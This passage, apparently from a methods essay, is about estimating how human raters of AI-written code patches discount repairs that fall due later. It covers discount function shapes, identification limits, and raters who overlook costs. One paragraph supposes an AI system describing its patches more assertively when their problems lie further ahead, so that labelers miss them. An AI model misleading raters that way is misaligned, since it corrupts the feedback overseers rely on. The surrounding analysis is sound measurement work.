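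A difference in immediate quality does not cancel. Suppose raters would choose patch A 55% of the time if neither patch needed repair, perhaps because its code is shorter. Its log-odds would then start from 0.2 rather than zero, so the same two shares would mean that the repair lowers the log-odds by 1.4 and 1.0, and the rate would drop to 0.0037. Suppose instead that only 45% would choose patch A without a repair, perhaps because its code is untidy. The repair would then lower the log-odds by 1.0 and 0.6, and the rate would be 0.0057. A seemingly negligible quality difference can move the rate by about a fifth in either direction, which is a good reason to estimate the difference rather than assume it is zero.

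The calculation also assumes that only the delay changed between the two sets of labels and that every rater noticed the repair.

### Choosing the shape of the discount function

The two shares, 23.1% and 31.0%, determine the discount factor for a 90-day delay, but a developer may need the factor for a one-year delay. Every form in the table reproduces both shares exactly.

| Form | Fitted value (per day) | Weight after 365 days | Four hours count as | Predicted share for patch A |
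|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ρ = 0.0045 | 0.19 | 46 minutes | 44% |
| Hyperbolic | k = 0.0056 | 0.33 | 79 minutes | 40% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β set at 0.7 | ρ = 0.00054 | 0.57 | 138 minutes | 33% |
| Straight line | loss of 0.0037 | −0.35 | −84 minutes | 60% |

For a repair one year away, a developer's correction would be about fivefold under the exponential form and threefold under the hyperbolic. The existing labels can't be used to tell the two forms apart, because nobody has yet rated a repair that far away. A small batch of such ratings wouldn't be enough either, because the shares the two forms predict differ by only four percentage points.

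The quasi-hyperbolic form is harder to estimate because it has two parameters and only one ratio to fit them to. If β is 1, it reduces to the exponential form and gives a weight of 0.19 at a year. If the whole drop happens immediately, with no further discounting, β and the weight at a year are both 0.67. Any β between 0.67 and 1 fits the ratio equally well.

For such raters, the estimated rate depends heavily on the earlier delay. With β at 0.7, comparing "now" with 90 days gives an apparent rate of 0.0045 a day. If the earlier repair is due tomorrow instead, β appears in both coefficients and cancels, and the ratio formula gives 0.00054, about an eighth as much. Researchers should therefore report both delays with any rate and decide whether a repair "due now" means this minute or this week.

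**A free coefficient for each delay band** avoids having to choose a shape for the discount function. Researchers sort the repairs into bands, such as today, about three months and about a year, and estimate a separate β(d) for each. Zilinskas and colleagues did something similar with conversation length instead of delay. In an equation with only formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of a response being preferred when people voted after one question, and 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. The log-odds coefficients are 0.263 and 0.071, and the ratio of the second to the first, 0.27, is the same kind of quantity as the discount factor. However, users chose whether to continue, so the difference may reflect who stayed or what they asked.

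Fitting a separate coefficient for each delay band can reveal a wrong assumption about the shape of the discount curve. If the true curve is hyperbolic, the ratio formula gives 0.0045 a day between now and 90 days but only 0.0026 between 90 days and a year, whereas an exponential curve gives the same rate for both intervals. However, each band's coefficient has to be estimated from that band's own labels. With few labels, the coefficient at a year may well come out above the one at 90 days by chance. The coefficients also provide no estimate for delays outside the bands, and a wide band averages over the delays inside it.

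**A linear interaction** adds the product of hours and delay to the regression, so the coefficient falls in a straight line as delay increases. It needs one extra parameter and no special software, and it is a reasonable first test of whether delay matters. But it fails as a discount function at longer delays. A line through 1.2 and 0.8 reaches zero at 270 days, and by 365 days it predicts that 60% of raters would choose patch A because of its repair. Even within the first 90 days, its slope poorly estimates the discount rate. The line loses 0.0037 of the original weight per day, compared with an exponential rate of 0.0045 and a hyperbolic k of 0.0056.

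**A nonlinear discount function** keeps the weight between zero and one and pools the labels from all delays into one or two parameters. The price is a commitment to a shape. With R for the ratio β(d₁)/β(d₂), the hyperbolic counterpart of the ratio formula is

$$k = \frac{R-1}{d_2 - R\,d_1} .$$

If the earlier repair is due now, the denominator is just the later delay, and R = 1.5 gives the 0.0056 in the table. With delays of 30 and 90 days, no value of k can produce a ratio of three or more, because tripling the delay always divides a hyperbolic weight by less than three. An exponential curve doesn't have this limit. If raters gave a 30-day repair four times the weight of a 90-day one, the hyperbolic form would be wrong.

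Greco and Rago (2023), in *Discounting and Impatience*, criticise the hyperbolic form for this lack of flexibility. It can't describe people whose discount rate rises with the delay, nor people whose rate falls very sharply. One of their families of functions, which builds on work by Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, handles both. For delays counted from today it becomes

$$D(d) = \exp\!\left(-r\,\frac{1-e^{-\gamma d}}{\gamma}\right) ,$$

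where r is the daily discount rate at the start and γ (not a style coefficient here) is the speed at which that rate fades. A γ close to zero gives the exponential form, and a negative γ gives a rate that rises. A rising rate is quite plausible for code. If raters expect the company to replace the program in about six months, they may treat all repairs before then as equally bad and later ones as hardly worth mentioning.

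A more flexible function makes extrapolation even less certain. With either γ = 0.01 or γ = −0.005, the function passes through 0.67 at 90 days, but at a year it reaches 0.51 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Data from two delays can't distinguish these curves, so a study meant to support conclusions about a year should include repairs that fall due in a year. With three or more delays, it makes sense to estimate free coefficients first, look at their shape, and then fit the simplest function that matches it.

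### The monotonicity problem

To infer a discount rate from a choice share, researchers need the share to move in one direction as the rate rises, a property economists call monotonicity. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this property often fails in random utility models, which add a random disturbance to each option's value. Bradley-Terry is one of these models.

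In one example, a person chooses between two incomes of $15,000 a year. One rises to $20,000 in year 5 only, and the other to $21,000 in year 10 only. The more someone discounts, the less often they should choose the later bonus. In the model, the share of choices going to the later bonus falls only until the discount rate reaches 0.19 a year, and then that share climbs back towards a half. At very high rates both bonuses are worth almost nothing today, so the gap between them disappears and the choice depends on the random disturbance. The same share can therefore fit two different discount rates, and the usual fitting method cannot return a rate above a certain ceiling.

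Their test for the problem is simple. The share is monotone if and only if the difference in value between the options moves in one direction as the parameter rises. For patches A and B the difference is

$$(q_A - q_B) - 4\kappa\, e^{-\rho d} ,$$

which rises steadily with ρ for any positive delay, whatever the difference in quality. The hyperbolic form passes in the same way. So the problem doesn't arise when one patch needs no repair. Apesteguia and Ballester reach the same result for payments that differ only in the present and at one later date. In the worked example patch A's share climbs from 23.1% at a rate of zero towards 50%. An even split is sensible at the top end, because a rater who gives the future no weight has no reason to prefer either patch.

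The problem returns when both patches need repairs later. Suppose patch C works as well as patch A today and needs three hours of repair in 30 days, while patch A still needs four hours in 90 days. A rater who doesn't discount should lean towards patch C, and with κ at 0.3 the model gives patch A 43% of the labels. Patch A's share reaches 50% at a discount rate of 0.0048 a day, where the longer delay offsets the extra hour of work. It peaks at 57% at a rate of 0.023, then falls towards 50%. A share of 55% therefore fits both a rate of 0.011 and a rate of 0.047, or half-lives of about 63 and 15 days. Comparing patch A with patch B would separate the two, since patch A should win 39% of those labels at the lower rate and almost 50% at the higher.

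Whether this is a flaw in the model is debatable. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) is about attitudes to risk, but its argument also applies to delay. If a preference weakens as a parameter rises, a choice share that drifts back to 50% is reasonable, and the mistake is using that pair of options to measure the parameter. That seems right for patches A and C, because an extremely impatient rater hardly cares about either repair, so it is unsurprising that she chooses almost at random. The estimate is still ambiguous, whether or not the model is flawed.

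When Keffert and Schweizer assumed the same noise level for every person in an existing experiment, the individual estimates of risk aversion bunched in a narrow range. When they allowed each person a different noise level, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other methods. In the patch model, κ determines the amount of noise, so using one κ for everyone could distort individual discount rates in a similar way.

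Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the randomness in the discount rate instead of the options' values. In their random parameter model, a rater's discount rate varies from one choice to the next, and she picks whichever option is better at her current rate. Between patches A and C, she would choose A whenever her rate exceeded 0.0048, so A's share could only rise as her typical rate rose. Patches A and B are equally good today, but only A needs a repair, so B is better at every rate and the model predicts that nobody will choose A. It could not produce a 23.1% share for A unless the researchers added another source of error.

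The difference may be small in practice. When Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to the time choices of 253 people in an experiment, they got rates of 0.27 and 0.26. They also note that the problem with time preferences arises mostly when payments are very distant, which is seldom the case in experiments. For AI outputs, the ordinary Bradley-Terry form with the cost term is adequate as long as many of the comparisons include an output with no delayed cost. Before collecting labels on pairs in which both outputs have a delayed cost, researchers can plot each pair's difference in discounted cost against the discount rate and leave out any pair whose curve changes direction within the range of rates they think plausible.

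## What the data must contain to fix the rate

The ratio formula turns any two choice shares into a discount rate, even when something other than delay made the shares differ. This is an identification problem, so collecting more labels of the wrong kind does not correct a wrong or ambiguous rate.

### What has to vary and what has to stay the same

Suppose every label concerns a four-hour repair due in 90 days, and raters choose patch A 31.0% of the time. The log-odds are −0.8, so κD(90) × 4 = 0.8. Raters may give each hour of repair a weight of κ = 0.3 and discount it to two thirds, or they may give it a weight of κ = 0.2 and not discount it at all. A million more labels at 90 days would make the 0.8 more precise but would not separate κ from D. Changing the size of the repair wouldn't help either, because an eight-hour repair at 90 days would give log-odds of −1.6 in both cases.

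The delay therefore has to vary, and whatever else affects the choice has to stay the same or be measurable. With those other influences written out, the log-odds of choosing patch A are

$$\ell(d) = \Delta q - \kappa\,\pi(d)\,D(d)\,c(d) .$$

Here Δq is the difference in immediate quality, π(d) is the chance that anyone will ever have to do the repair, and c(d) is the hours it will take. The ratio formula treats every change in the product as a change in D, so if π(d) or c(d) also changes with the delay, the estimate of D includes that change.

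An unknown Δq causes trouble even when it is constant. Under exponential discounting, a third delay seems to solve the problem. With equally spaced delays of 0, 90 and 180 days, Δq cancels from the differences:

$$\frac{\ell(180)-\ell(90)}{\ell(90)-\ell(0)} = e^{-90\rho} .$$

But this depends on the exponential form being right. Suppose the patches are equally good and raters discount hyperbolically with k = 0.0056, so that the three log-odds are −1.2, −0.8 and −0.6. An exponential model with ρ = 0.0077 and Δq = −0.4 reproduces all three exactly, but its discount rate is too high and its Δq wrongly implies that patch A is lower in quality. Researchers can distinguish the two models by asking raters to compare patch B with a version of patch A that needs no repair. Patch A should win half of those comparisons if the hyperbolic model is right, and only 40% if the exponential one is.

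### How many delays each function needs

The table assumes that researchers have measured Δq with such a repair-free comparison. Without one, each function needs at least one more delay.

| Discount function | Unknowns | Delays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | κ, ρ | Any two |
| Hyperbolic | κ, k | Any two |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | κ, β, ρ | Now and two later dates |
| Greco and Rago's function | κ, r, γ | Any three |
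| Free coefficients | κ and one factor per delay | Now and every delay of interest |

These are the minimum numbers for estimating the parameters. Checking whether the function has the right shape takes at least one more delay.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the only parametric form in the table that needs labels about a repair due now. β multiplies κ in the same way at every later date, so labels about later repairs give only the product κβ. If a repair lowers the log-odds by 0.80 when due in 90 days and by 0.69 when due in a year, ρ is 0.00054 a day, but β could be 0.7, or it could be 1 with κ 30% smaller. β doesn't apply to a repair due now, so labels about one give κ itself. If that repair lowers the log-odds by 1.2, β is 0.7.

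The later dates also need to be far apart. Suppose the researchers use 60 and 90 days instead of 90 days and a year, and they overestimate the 60-day coefficient by 0.03. They would then estimate ρ at 0.0017, about three times its true value, and β at 0.78. With 90 days and a year, an error of 0.03 in the one-year coefficient would move ρ only to 0.0007 and β to 0.71.

### Discount factors in repeated choices

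Economists face a similar problem when they study repeated choices. In 1987, the economist John Rust analysed how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided in each period whether to keep running a bus or replace its engine. Keeping the old engine avoids the cost of a new one now but adds mileage, which affects later costs and decisions. Economists call a model of such choices a dynamic discrete choice model. Its discount factor, written δ here, is the weight of a payoff one period away.

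Zurcher's choices can't determine δ by themselves. For any δ, some set of payoffs reproduces the choices exactly, just as a smaller κ could make up for a larger D in the labels at 90 days. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) notes that most studies set the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

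The usual way to estimate δ is to find an exclusion restriction, a variable that changes future payoffs but not current ones. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. Two patients at different points below the first threshold pay the same for a prescription today, but the one closer to it is more likely to face full prices soon. If she already buys less than the other patient, she gives weight to the future.

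Subtracting the log-odds in one situation from those in the other removes the current payoff and leaves a single equation:

$$\ell_1 - \ell_2 = \delta\,(a_0 + a_1\delta + a_2\delta^2 + \dots) .$$

Researchers can calculate each a from how often people choose each option and how their circumstances then change. The bracket contains δ because the value of the next period includes the discounted value of all later periods, so the equation can have several solutions. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, the log-odds differ by 0.04, and both δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95 fit. A person who cares little about a large future difference can make the same choices as someone who cares a lot about a small one.

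The equation has only one solution if all the terms after a₀ are zero. This happens with the buses because replacing the engine next period resets the mileage to zero, whatever was chosen today. More generally, if the effect of today's choice disappears after n periods of taking the same reference option, the equation has at most n solutions. The exclusion restriction must also be true. For the buses, it would mean that running costs are the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable. Sometimes we can detect a false restriction because no δ solves the equation, but a false restriction can also give an ordinary-looking value of δ.

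*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; posted in 2025) extends the method to quasi-hyperbolic discounting by people who foresee their own future present bias. Two periods of data determine only the product βδ. Separating β from δ takes at least three periods and two exclusion restrictions, and even then several pairs of values may fit.

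Being able to separate β and δ in principle doesn't make the estimates precise. The paper simulates a million people over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Across 100 simulated datasets, the estimated pairs were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the estimate of the product was much more reliable than the estimate of β or δ alone. An exponential model fitted to such data gave a discount factor of 0.40, with no sign of present bias. Abbring and colleagues suggest building future studies around preference reversals, as experimenters do.

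### What carries over to a single comparison

Delay is an exclusion restriction for the two patches because it changes when the repair falls due without changing today's fix. The equation is simpler than in the bus problem because a rater chooses once and no later choice depends on her pick, so the log-odds are linear in D(d). Once researchers know Δq and κ, only one value of D(90) fits, so the multiple solutions in Abbring and Daljord's equation don't arise. However, one share can still fit two rates when both patches need later repairs, as with patches A and C.

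In the bus problem, researchers can use later choices to work out how much is at stake in later periods, and so calculate the a terms. Preference labels include no later choices, so researchers have to estimate the stakes from comparisons at other delays, ideally including a repair due now. The labels also don't record what delay the rater had in mind, whereas the data on Zurcher's buses include their mileage.

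Some of the failures do carry over. Abbring and Daljord show that if a firm can enter and leave a market at no cost, its entry decisions contain no information about its discount factor, because it can maximise profit in each period separately. Similarly, raters who don't mind a repair even when it is due today have a κ of zero, so their labels contain no information about the rate. The two-period result for present bias also carries over, because labels that cover only "now" and one later date give only the product of β and the exponential factor.

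Single comparisons avoid another difficulty that affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from a series of actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount non-exponentially, their actions generally don't reveal enough about their goals to determine what would be best for them. In one of its examples, a person who discounts hyperbolically buys a gym membership intending to exercise, then prefers to go home, much as the programmer abandoned her plan to do the early repair.

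A rater who chooses once can't change her mind in this way, but she may imagine that the user will. If she expects him to put off the repair again after the 90 days, she is judging a longer delay. The description of the patch should therefore say that the repair can't be postponed further.

### Doubt that the repair will ever be needed

A company may scrap or replace a program before anyone has to repair it. Suppose that each day there is a constant chance h that this happens, so that the chance of still needing the repair after d days is e^(−hd). If raters discount exponentially and know h, the repair lowers the log-odds by

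$$\beta(d) = \kappa c\, e^{-hd}\, e^{-\rho d} = \kappa c\, e^{-(\rho+h)d} .$$

The labels determine only the sum ρ + h. Labels at more delays don't separate the two rates, because both enter in the same way at every delay.

In the worked example, the sum of h and ρ is 0.0045 a day. If half of all such programs disappear within 154 days, h is 0.0045 (ln 2 divided by 154), so ρ is zero and the raters aren't discounting time. If half disappear within a year, h is 0.0019 and ρ is 0.0026. If half disappear within 100 days, ρ is −0.0024, meaning that raters give later hours of repair more weight than earlier ones. The 154 days was calculated from invented shares and isn't a measured lifespan for code.

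Doubt can imitate the other discount functions too. A rater may not know h and may consider a range of values, with small ones more likely than large ones. If her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, her average chance of needing the repair is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\mu}\,e^{-h/\mu}\,e^{-hd}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+\mu d} .$$

This is the hyperbolic function with k = μ, though the rater has no time preference. Programs that have lasted a long time are probably durable, so she assigns a smaller risk to each further day. If users discard 30% of patches before the next morning and keep the rest indefinitely, the labels will look quasi-hyperbolic with β = 0.7. A good fit to the hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic form is therefore weak evidence that raters are impatient.

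A developer who wants raters' total weight on later repairs can use ρ + h directly. Estimating ρ alone requires information about h from another source. Researchers can tell raters that the program will stay in use. They can also state the chance that it will and vary that chance separately from the delay. If a repair with a stated 50% chance of happening lowers the log-odds half as much as a certain one at the same delay, raters are probably using the stated chances as given. For an existing dataset, records of how long similar programs last can suggest a value of h, but the estimate requires the value that raters believed.

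### Repairs that grow and repairs of different sizes

Badly written code often gets harder to repair as other people build on it. If a repair that takes c hours today grows at a rate g per day, it will take ce^(gd) hours after d days. An analyst who enters today's hours in the model will estimate ρ + h − g instead of ρ + h. Suppose the program has no chance of being scrapped, and raters discount at 0.0045 a day and expect the repair to grow at the same rate. They expect a four-hour repair to take six hours after 90 days, but they give those hours two-thirds weight, so the repair still counts as four hours. They will therefore choose patch A 23.1% of the time at every delay, and the analyst will estimate a discount rate of zero.

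The description should therefore state how long the repair will take on the day it falls due. Raters who read "a repair that would take four hours today" have to guess how much it will grow by then. Abbring and colleagues make a similar point about a well-known preference reversal, in which people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. These choices fit exponential discounting if the value of an apple to a person varies by date.

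Repairs of different sizes cause another problem if annoyance isn't proportional to hours. The earlier ratio used the same four hours at both delays, so the way annoyance grows with hours cancelled out. In an existing dataset, though, the repairs that come later may also be larger. Suppose the annoyance of c hours is proportional to c^α. An analyst who assumes α = 1 and compares c₁ hours at delay d₁ with c₂ hours at delay d₂ will get

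$$\hat\rho = \rho + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\ln(c_2/c_1)}{d_2-d_1} .$$

The data must include at least two repair sizes at the same delay, so that α, the exponent on repair hours, can be estimated separately from the discount rate. If an eight-hour repair lowers the log-odds three times as much as a two-hour repair due on the same day, α is ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79. If instead every two-hour repair is due now and every eight-hour repair is due in 90 days, the effects of size and delay can't be separated, and a fit that assumes α is 1 can get the rate wrong. With a true rate of 0.0045 per day, it estimates 0.0076 if α is actually 0.8 and 0.0014 if α is 1.2.

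α also affects the result when it is reported in hours. With a discount factor of 0.67, four hours 90 days from now are equivalent to about two hours and 40 minutes today if α is 1, and about two hours and 25 minutes if α is 0.8.

### Length, polish and quality

Patches that need a later repair may also be longer or better presented than patches that don't. If this difference is the same at every delay, it becomes part of Δq and can be measured using a repair-free version of the same patch. A difference that changes with the delay is more harmful. Suppose patches with repairs due in 90 days are more polished than those with repairs due now, and this adds 0.1 to their log-odds. The repair then appears to lower the log-odds at 90 days by 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the estimated discount rate rises from 0.0045 to 0.0060.

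Adding a term for length or polish seems an obvious remedy, but it can fail completely. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied language models that compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. In their model, answer i has a score of θᵢ + γxᵢ, where θᵢ is its own quality, xᵢ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and γ is the judge's bias towards elaboration. For any number a,

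$$\theta_i + \gamma x_i = (\theta_i + a x_i) + (\gamma - a)\,x_i .$$

An elaborate answer with a total score of 1 may have a quality of 1 and no bonus from bias, or a quality of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.6. Every comparison has the same probability in both cases. If each answer has its own unrestricted quality and only one level of elaboration, the comparisons can't separate quality from bias.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this with four judges and sets of 8 to 40 contents, each in a terse and an elaborate version. When their model gave each version a separate quality, changing γ made no difference to how well the model could fit the judgements, even with 26 times as many comparisons. When both versions of the same content shared one quality, the fit depended on γ. Across values within 1 of the best estimate, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 with 8 contents and by 172.7 with 40. The judges were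 language models, but the algebra applies equally to human raters.

Style coefficients on chatbot leaderboards are not arbitrary, however. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, but the length of its answers varies from vote to vote, so score and length are not perfectly correlated.

A discount rate has the same weakness as γ. If each patch appears with a single repair and a single delay, and the model gives each patch its own quality, any other discount function D′ will fit just as well as D after the change

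$$q_i' = q_i + \kappa\,\big[D'(d_i)-D(d_i)\big]\,c_i .$$

For example, patch A can have a total score of −0.8 if its quality is zero and its four-hour repair has a weight of two-thirds, or if its quality is 0.4 and the repair is not discounted.

To separate the effect of delay from that of quality, researchers can compare patch B with three versions of patch A that differ only in the repair described: none, four hours of work now, or four hours in 90 days. The code is identical in all three, so length and polish can't explain differences in how often raters choose A. If the log-odds of choosing A are 0.2, −1.0 and −0.6, the immediate repair lowers them by 1.2 and the delayed repair by 0.8, so the discount factor over 90 days is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Assigning the versions to raters at random also keeps differences between raters from being systematically correlated with the delays.

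Most existing datasets don't contain such versions, so analysts have to assume something about quality. They often use a statistical prior that treats quality as unrelated to the feature. In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that this prior helped only while the two were weakly correlated, and that it began to do harm at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. On machine-written summaries in which longer ones really were better, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. The assumption looks doubtful for repair hours too, because a programmer or AI system that leaves a lot of repair work has probably made other mistakes that raters can see.

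### A checklist, and bounds for when a condition fails

Before fitting a discount rate, researchers should check the following.

1. The labels cover enough delays for the chosen function, plus one to test its shape.
2. A repair-free comparison measures the difference in immediate quality.
3. Raters mind the repair when it is due now, so κ is clearly above zero.
4. The same outputs appear with different delays, and their length and polish don't change.
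5. Raters believe that the chance of needing the repair is the same at every delay, or the researchers have measured those beliefs.
6. The hours refer to the day the repair falls due, and either they are the same at every delay or the researchers have estimated α.
7. Raters are equally noisy, and equally likely to notice the repair, at every delay.

If a condition fails, it is better to report a range than a precise number that depends on a guess. Hao and colleagues derived such a range from weak assumptions about payoffs, using farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Assuming only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, they bounded the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 for fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time.

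The same approach works for the two patches. Each row of the table replaces one condition with a weaker assumption and keeps the rest. The apparent rate is 0.0045 a day in every row except the last, which uses the quasi-hyperbolic coefficients of 0.80 and 0.69.

| What researchers lack | Assumption in its place | Range to report |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the program disappears | Half of programs last at least a year | ρ from 0.0026 to 0.0045 |
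| The growth of the repair | Between 0 and 0.1% a day | ρ from 0.0045 to 0.0055 |
| The difference in immediate quality | Patch A would win 45% to 55% without the repair | ρ from 0.0037 to 0.0057 |
| Repairs of equal size (two hours now, eight hours at 90 days) | α between 0.8 and 1.2 | ρ from 0.0014 to 0.0076 |
| Labels beyond 90 days | Raters' daily discount rate is never negative and never rises with delay | Weight at a year from 0.19 to 0.67 |
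| A repair due now | β is no more than 1 | Weight at a year no more than 0.82 |

The range for labels beyond 90 days is wide. The lower end is the exponential forecast, and the upper end assumes that raters stop discounting after 90 days. A developer who needs a narrower range has to collect labels at longer delays or justify a particular discount function.

When two conditions fail, researchers should combine the assumptions and recalculate the range. If they know neither the chance that the program disappears nor the growth of the repair, combining the first two rows gives a range for ρ of 0.0026 to 0.0055. These ranges come from missing information, so more labels of the same kind won't narrow them. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If researchers know only that half of such programs last at least 154 days, the range for ρ starts at zero, and they can't conclude from the labels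 that raters discount time at all.

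## Telling an overlooked cost from a discounted one

In the worked example, raters chose patch A 23.1% of the time when its repair was due now and 31.0% of the time when it was due in 90 days. The ratio formula gives a discount rate of 0.0045 a day from these shares, on the assumption that every rater noticed the repair. If some raters miss it, and more of them miss the later one, raters who don't discount at all can produce the same shares. In code, for example, a problem that needs fixing today may make a test fail in front of the rater, while one that will take four hours to fix in three months may lie in how the program is organised, where a hurried rater won't look.

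### The detection mixture

Let π(d) be the detection probability, meaning the chance that a rater notices a repair due in d days. (The previous section used π(d) for the chance that anyone would have to do the repair, which we now treat as certain.) A rater who notices the repair weighs it after discounting. A rater who misses it compares immediate quality alone. Patch A's share is then a mixture:

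$$p(d) = \pi(d)\,\Lambda\big(\Delta q - \kappa D(d)\,c\big) + \big(1-\pi(d)\big)\,\Lambda(\Delta q), \qquad \Lambda(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

When the patches are equally good today, a rater who misses the repair chooses patch A half the time.

Suppose nobody discounts, 90% of raters notice a repair due now, and about 64% notice one due in 90 days. Suppose also that raters who notice the repair choose patch A 20.2% of the time, whenever it is due. The shares come out exactly as before:

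$$0.900 \times 20.16\% + 0.100 \times 50\% = 23.1\%$$

$$0.637 \times 20.16\% + 0.363 \times 50\% = 31.0\%$$

The only other change is the weight κ on an hour of repair, which is now 0.344 instead of 0.3. An analyst who fitted the exponential model to these labels would report a half-life of 154 days, even though the raters care as much about an hour in three months as about an hour today.

Many other detection probabilities would fit the labels equally well. Without discounting, the distance between patch A's share and 50% is proportional to the detection probability, π(d). That distance is 26.9 percentage points now and 19.0 points at 90 days, so the labels determine only the ratio of the two detection probabilities, 0.71. Detection could fall from 100% to 71%, or from 54% to 38%. Still more combinations fit if there is also some discounting.

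The estimated discount rate can be seriously wrong if raters notice a smaller share of repairs at the longer delay. The error is much smaller if detection is equally low at both delays. For example, if raters discounted at 0.0045 a day and noticed 70% of repairs at both delays, the ratio formula would give 0.0041.

### What raters miss

The best evidence on this concerns factual errors in text. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 outputs for ten types of error and another group score the same outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The team estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less.

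That result doesn't show whether the second group noticed the factual errors and forgave them or never checked. In a second experiment that bears on this question, the team instructed chatbots to answer either cautiously or with great authority. Three team members checked a subset of 300 outputs to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

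| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

If every error that the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. Individual crowdworkers may have done better, because the team combined several people's marks by majority in the first experiment and probably did so again here. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap is large, and the crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. People who only give an overall score have less reason to check facts.

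Assertive wording could easily distort an estimated discount rate. If an AI system describes its patches more confidently when their problems lie further in the future, labelers will miss more of the later problems, and their labels will make them seem more impatient than they are.

Newer studies of other labelling tasks also find that people miss a lot. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two people mark the errors in the same summaries. In the longer summaries, one marked 176 passages and the other 154, but their overlap score was only 0.34 (1 means they marked the same passages). For shorter summaries it was 0.28. Some of this difference must be disagreement about what counts as an error. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for signs of a speaker's characteristics, such as being vegetarian, in more than 10,000 pieces of text. The labels they applied were nearly always right, but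 for most characteristics they found only around half of the cases that an expert later confirmed. The expert reviewed texts on which the annotators and a language model had disagreed, so this figure probably exaggerates how much the annotators missed overall.

For code, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) summarises earlier research in which about 75% of reviewers' comments concerned maintainability, so programmers can evidently see this kind of problem. It also reports that 64.7% of proposed changes drew no comment, although a reviewer may say nothing because the code is fine. None of these studies compares detection of early and late costs, and the fall from 90% to 64% remains invented.

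### Telling raters about the repair

Researchers can separate the two accounts most directly with a disclosure arm, an experimental condition in which they tell raters what repair will be needed later and when. If raters had only overlooked the repair, both shares should move to 20.2%, because everyone now notices it and nobody discounts it. If they had already noticed and discounted it, the shares should stay at 23.1% and 31.0%.

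The comparison comes from research on sales tax. American shops usually show prices without the tax and add it at the till. A shopper pays it minutes after choosing a product, so impatience can't explain why anyone would ignore it. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers ignored it at a supermarket in Northern California, where the tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in 2006, they put an extra tag under the price of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the price with tax. In a classroom test, 18% of students calculated the total bill for two products roughly correctly with the ordinary price tags, and 75% did with the new ones.

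Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6% relative to other products in the same aisle and to two similar shops. The researchers estimated that a 1% price rise would cut sales by 1.59%. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, the tags would have worked like a price rise of 7.375% and cut sales by about 11.7%. The actual fall was 65% of that, which implies that shoppers had been giving the tax 35% of its proper weight. The drop was statistically significant by the usual test (p < 0.01). A stricter test, which compared it with 4,725 imaginary experiments on the same sales records, gave p = 0.07 for the quantity sold and 0.04 for revenue.

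Chetty and colleagues then asked whether shoppers ignored the tax because they didn't know about it. They surveyed 91 customers, and the typical customer correctly identified whether seven of eight products were taxable. Three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. Sales also recovered once the tags came down. The shoppers apparently knew about the tax but didn't think of it while choosing. Raters of code may differ, since some won't recognise a badly organised program however long they look at it.

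With labels, the disclosure arm gives a discount rate and a detection probability together. Suppose the disclosed shares turn out to be 20.2% now and 25.0% at 90 days. The log-odds are −1.38 and −1.10, so the discount factor is 0.80 and the rate is 0.0025 a day, a little over half the apparent rate. For equally good patches, detection is the undisclosed distance from 50% divided by the disclosed one:

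$$\pi(d) = \frac{0.5-p_{\text{undisclosed}}(d)}{0.5-p_{\text{disclosed}}(d)} .$$

This gives 90% now and 76% at 90 days. Raters in this example both overlook later repairs and discount them.

Disclosure can mislead if it changes how much weight people give a cost as well as whether they notice it. The tags may have put shoppers off simply because there were 750 of them, as Chetty and colleagues acknowledge. Raters may similarly infer from a notice about repair work that the researchers consider it important. Suppose all raters had already noticed the repair, and the notice makes them give each hour 25% more weight. The disclosed shares would be 18.2% and 26.9%. Their ratio would still give the right discount rate, because the extra weight cancels, but the detection formula would put the share of raters who had noticed at 85% and 82% instead of 100%. A disclosure arm is therefore safer for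 estimating the discount rate than for measuring how many raters overlooked the repair, provided the notice increases the weight by the same proportion at both delays.

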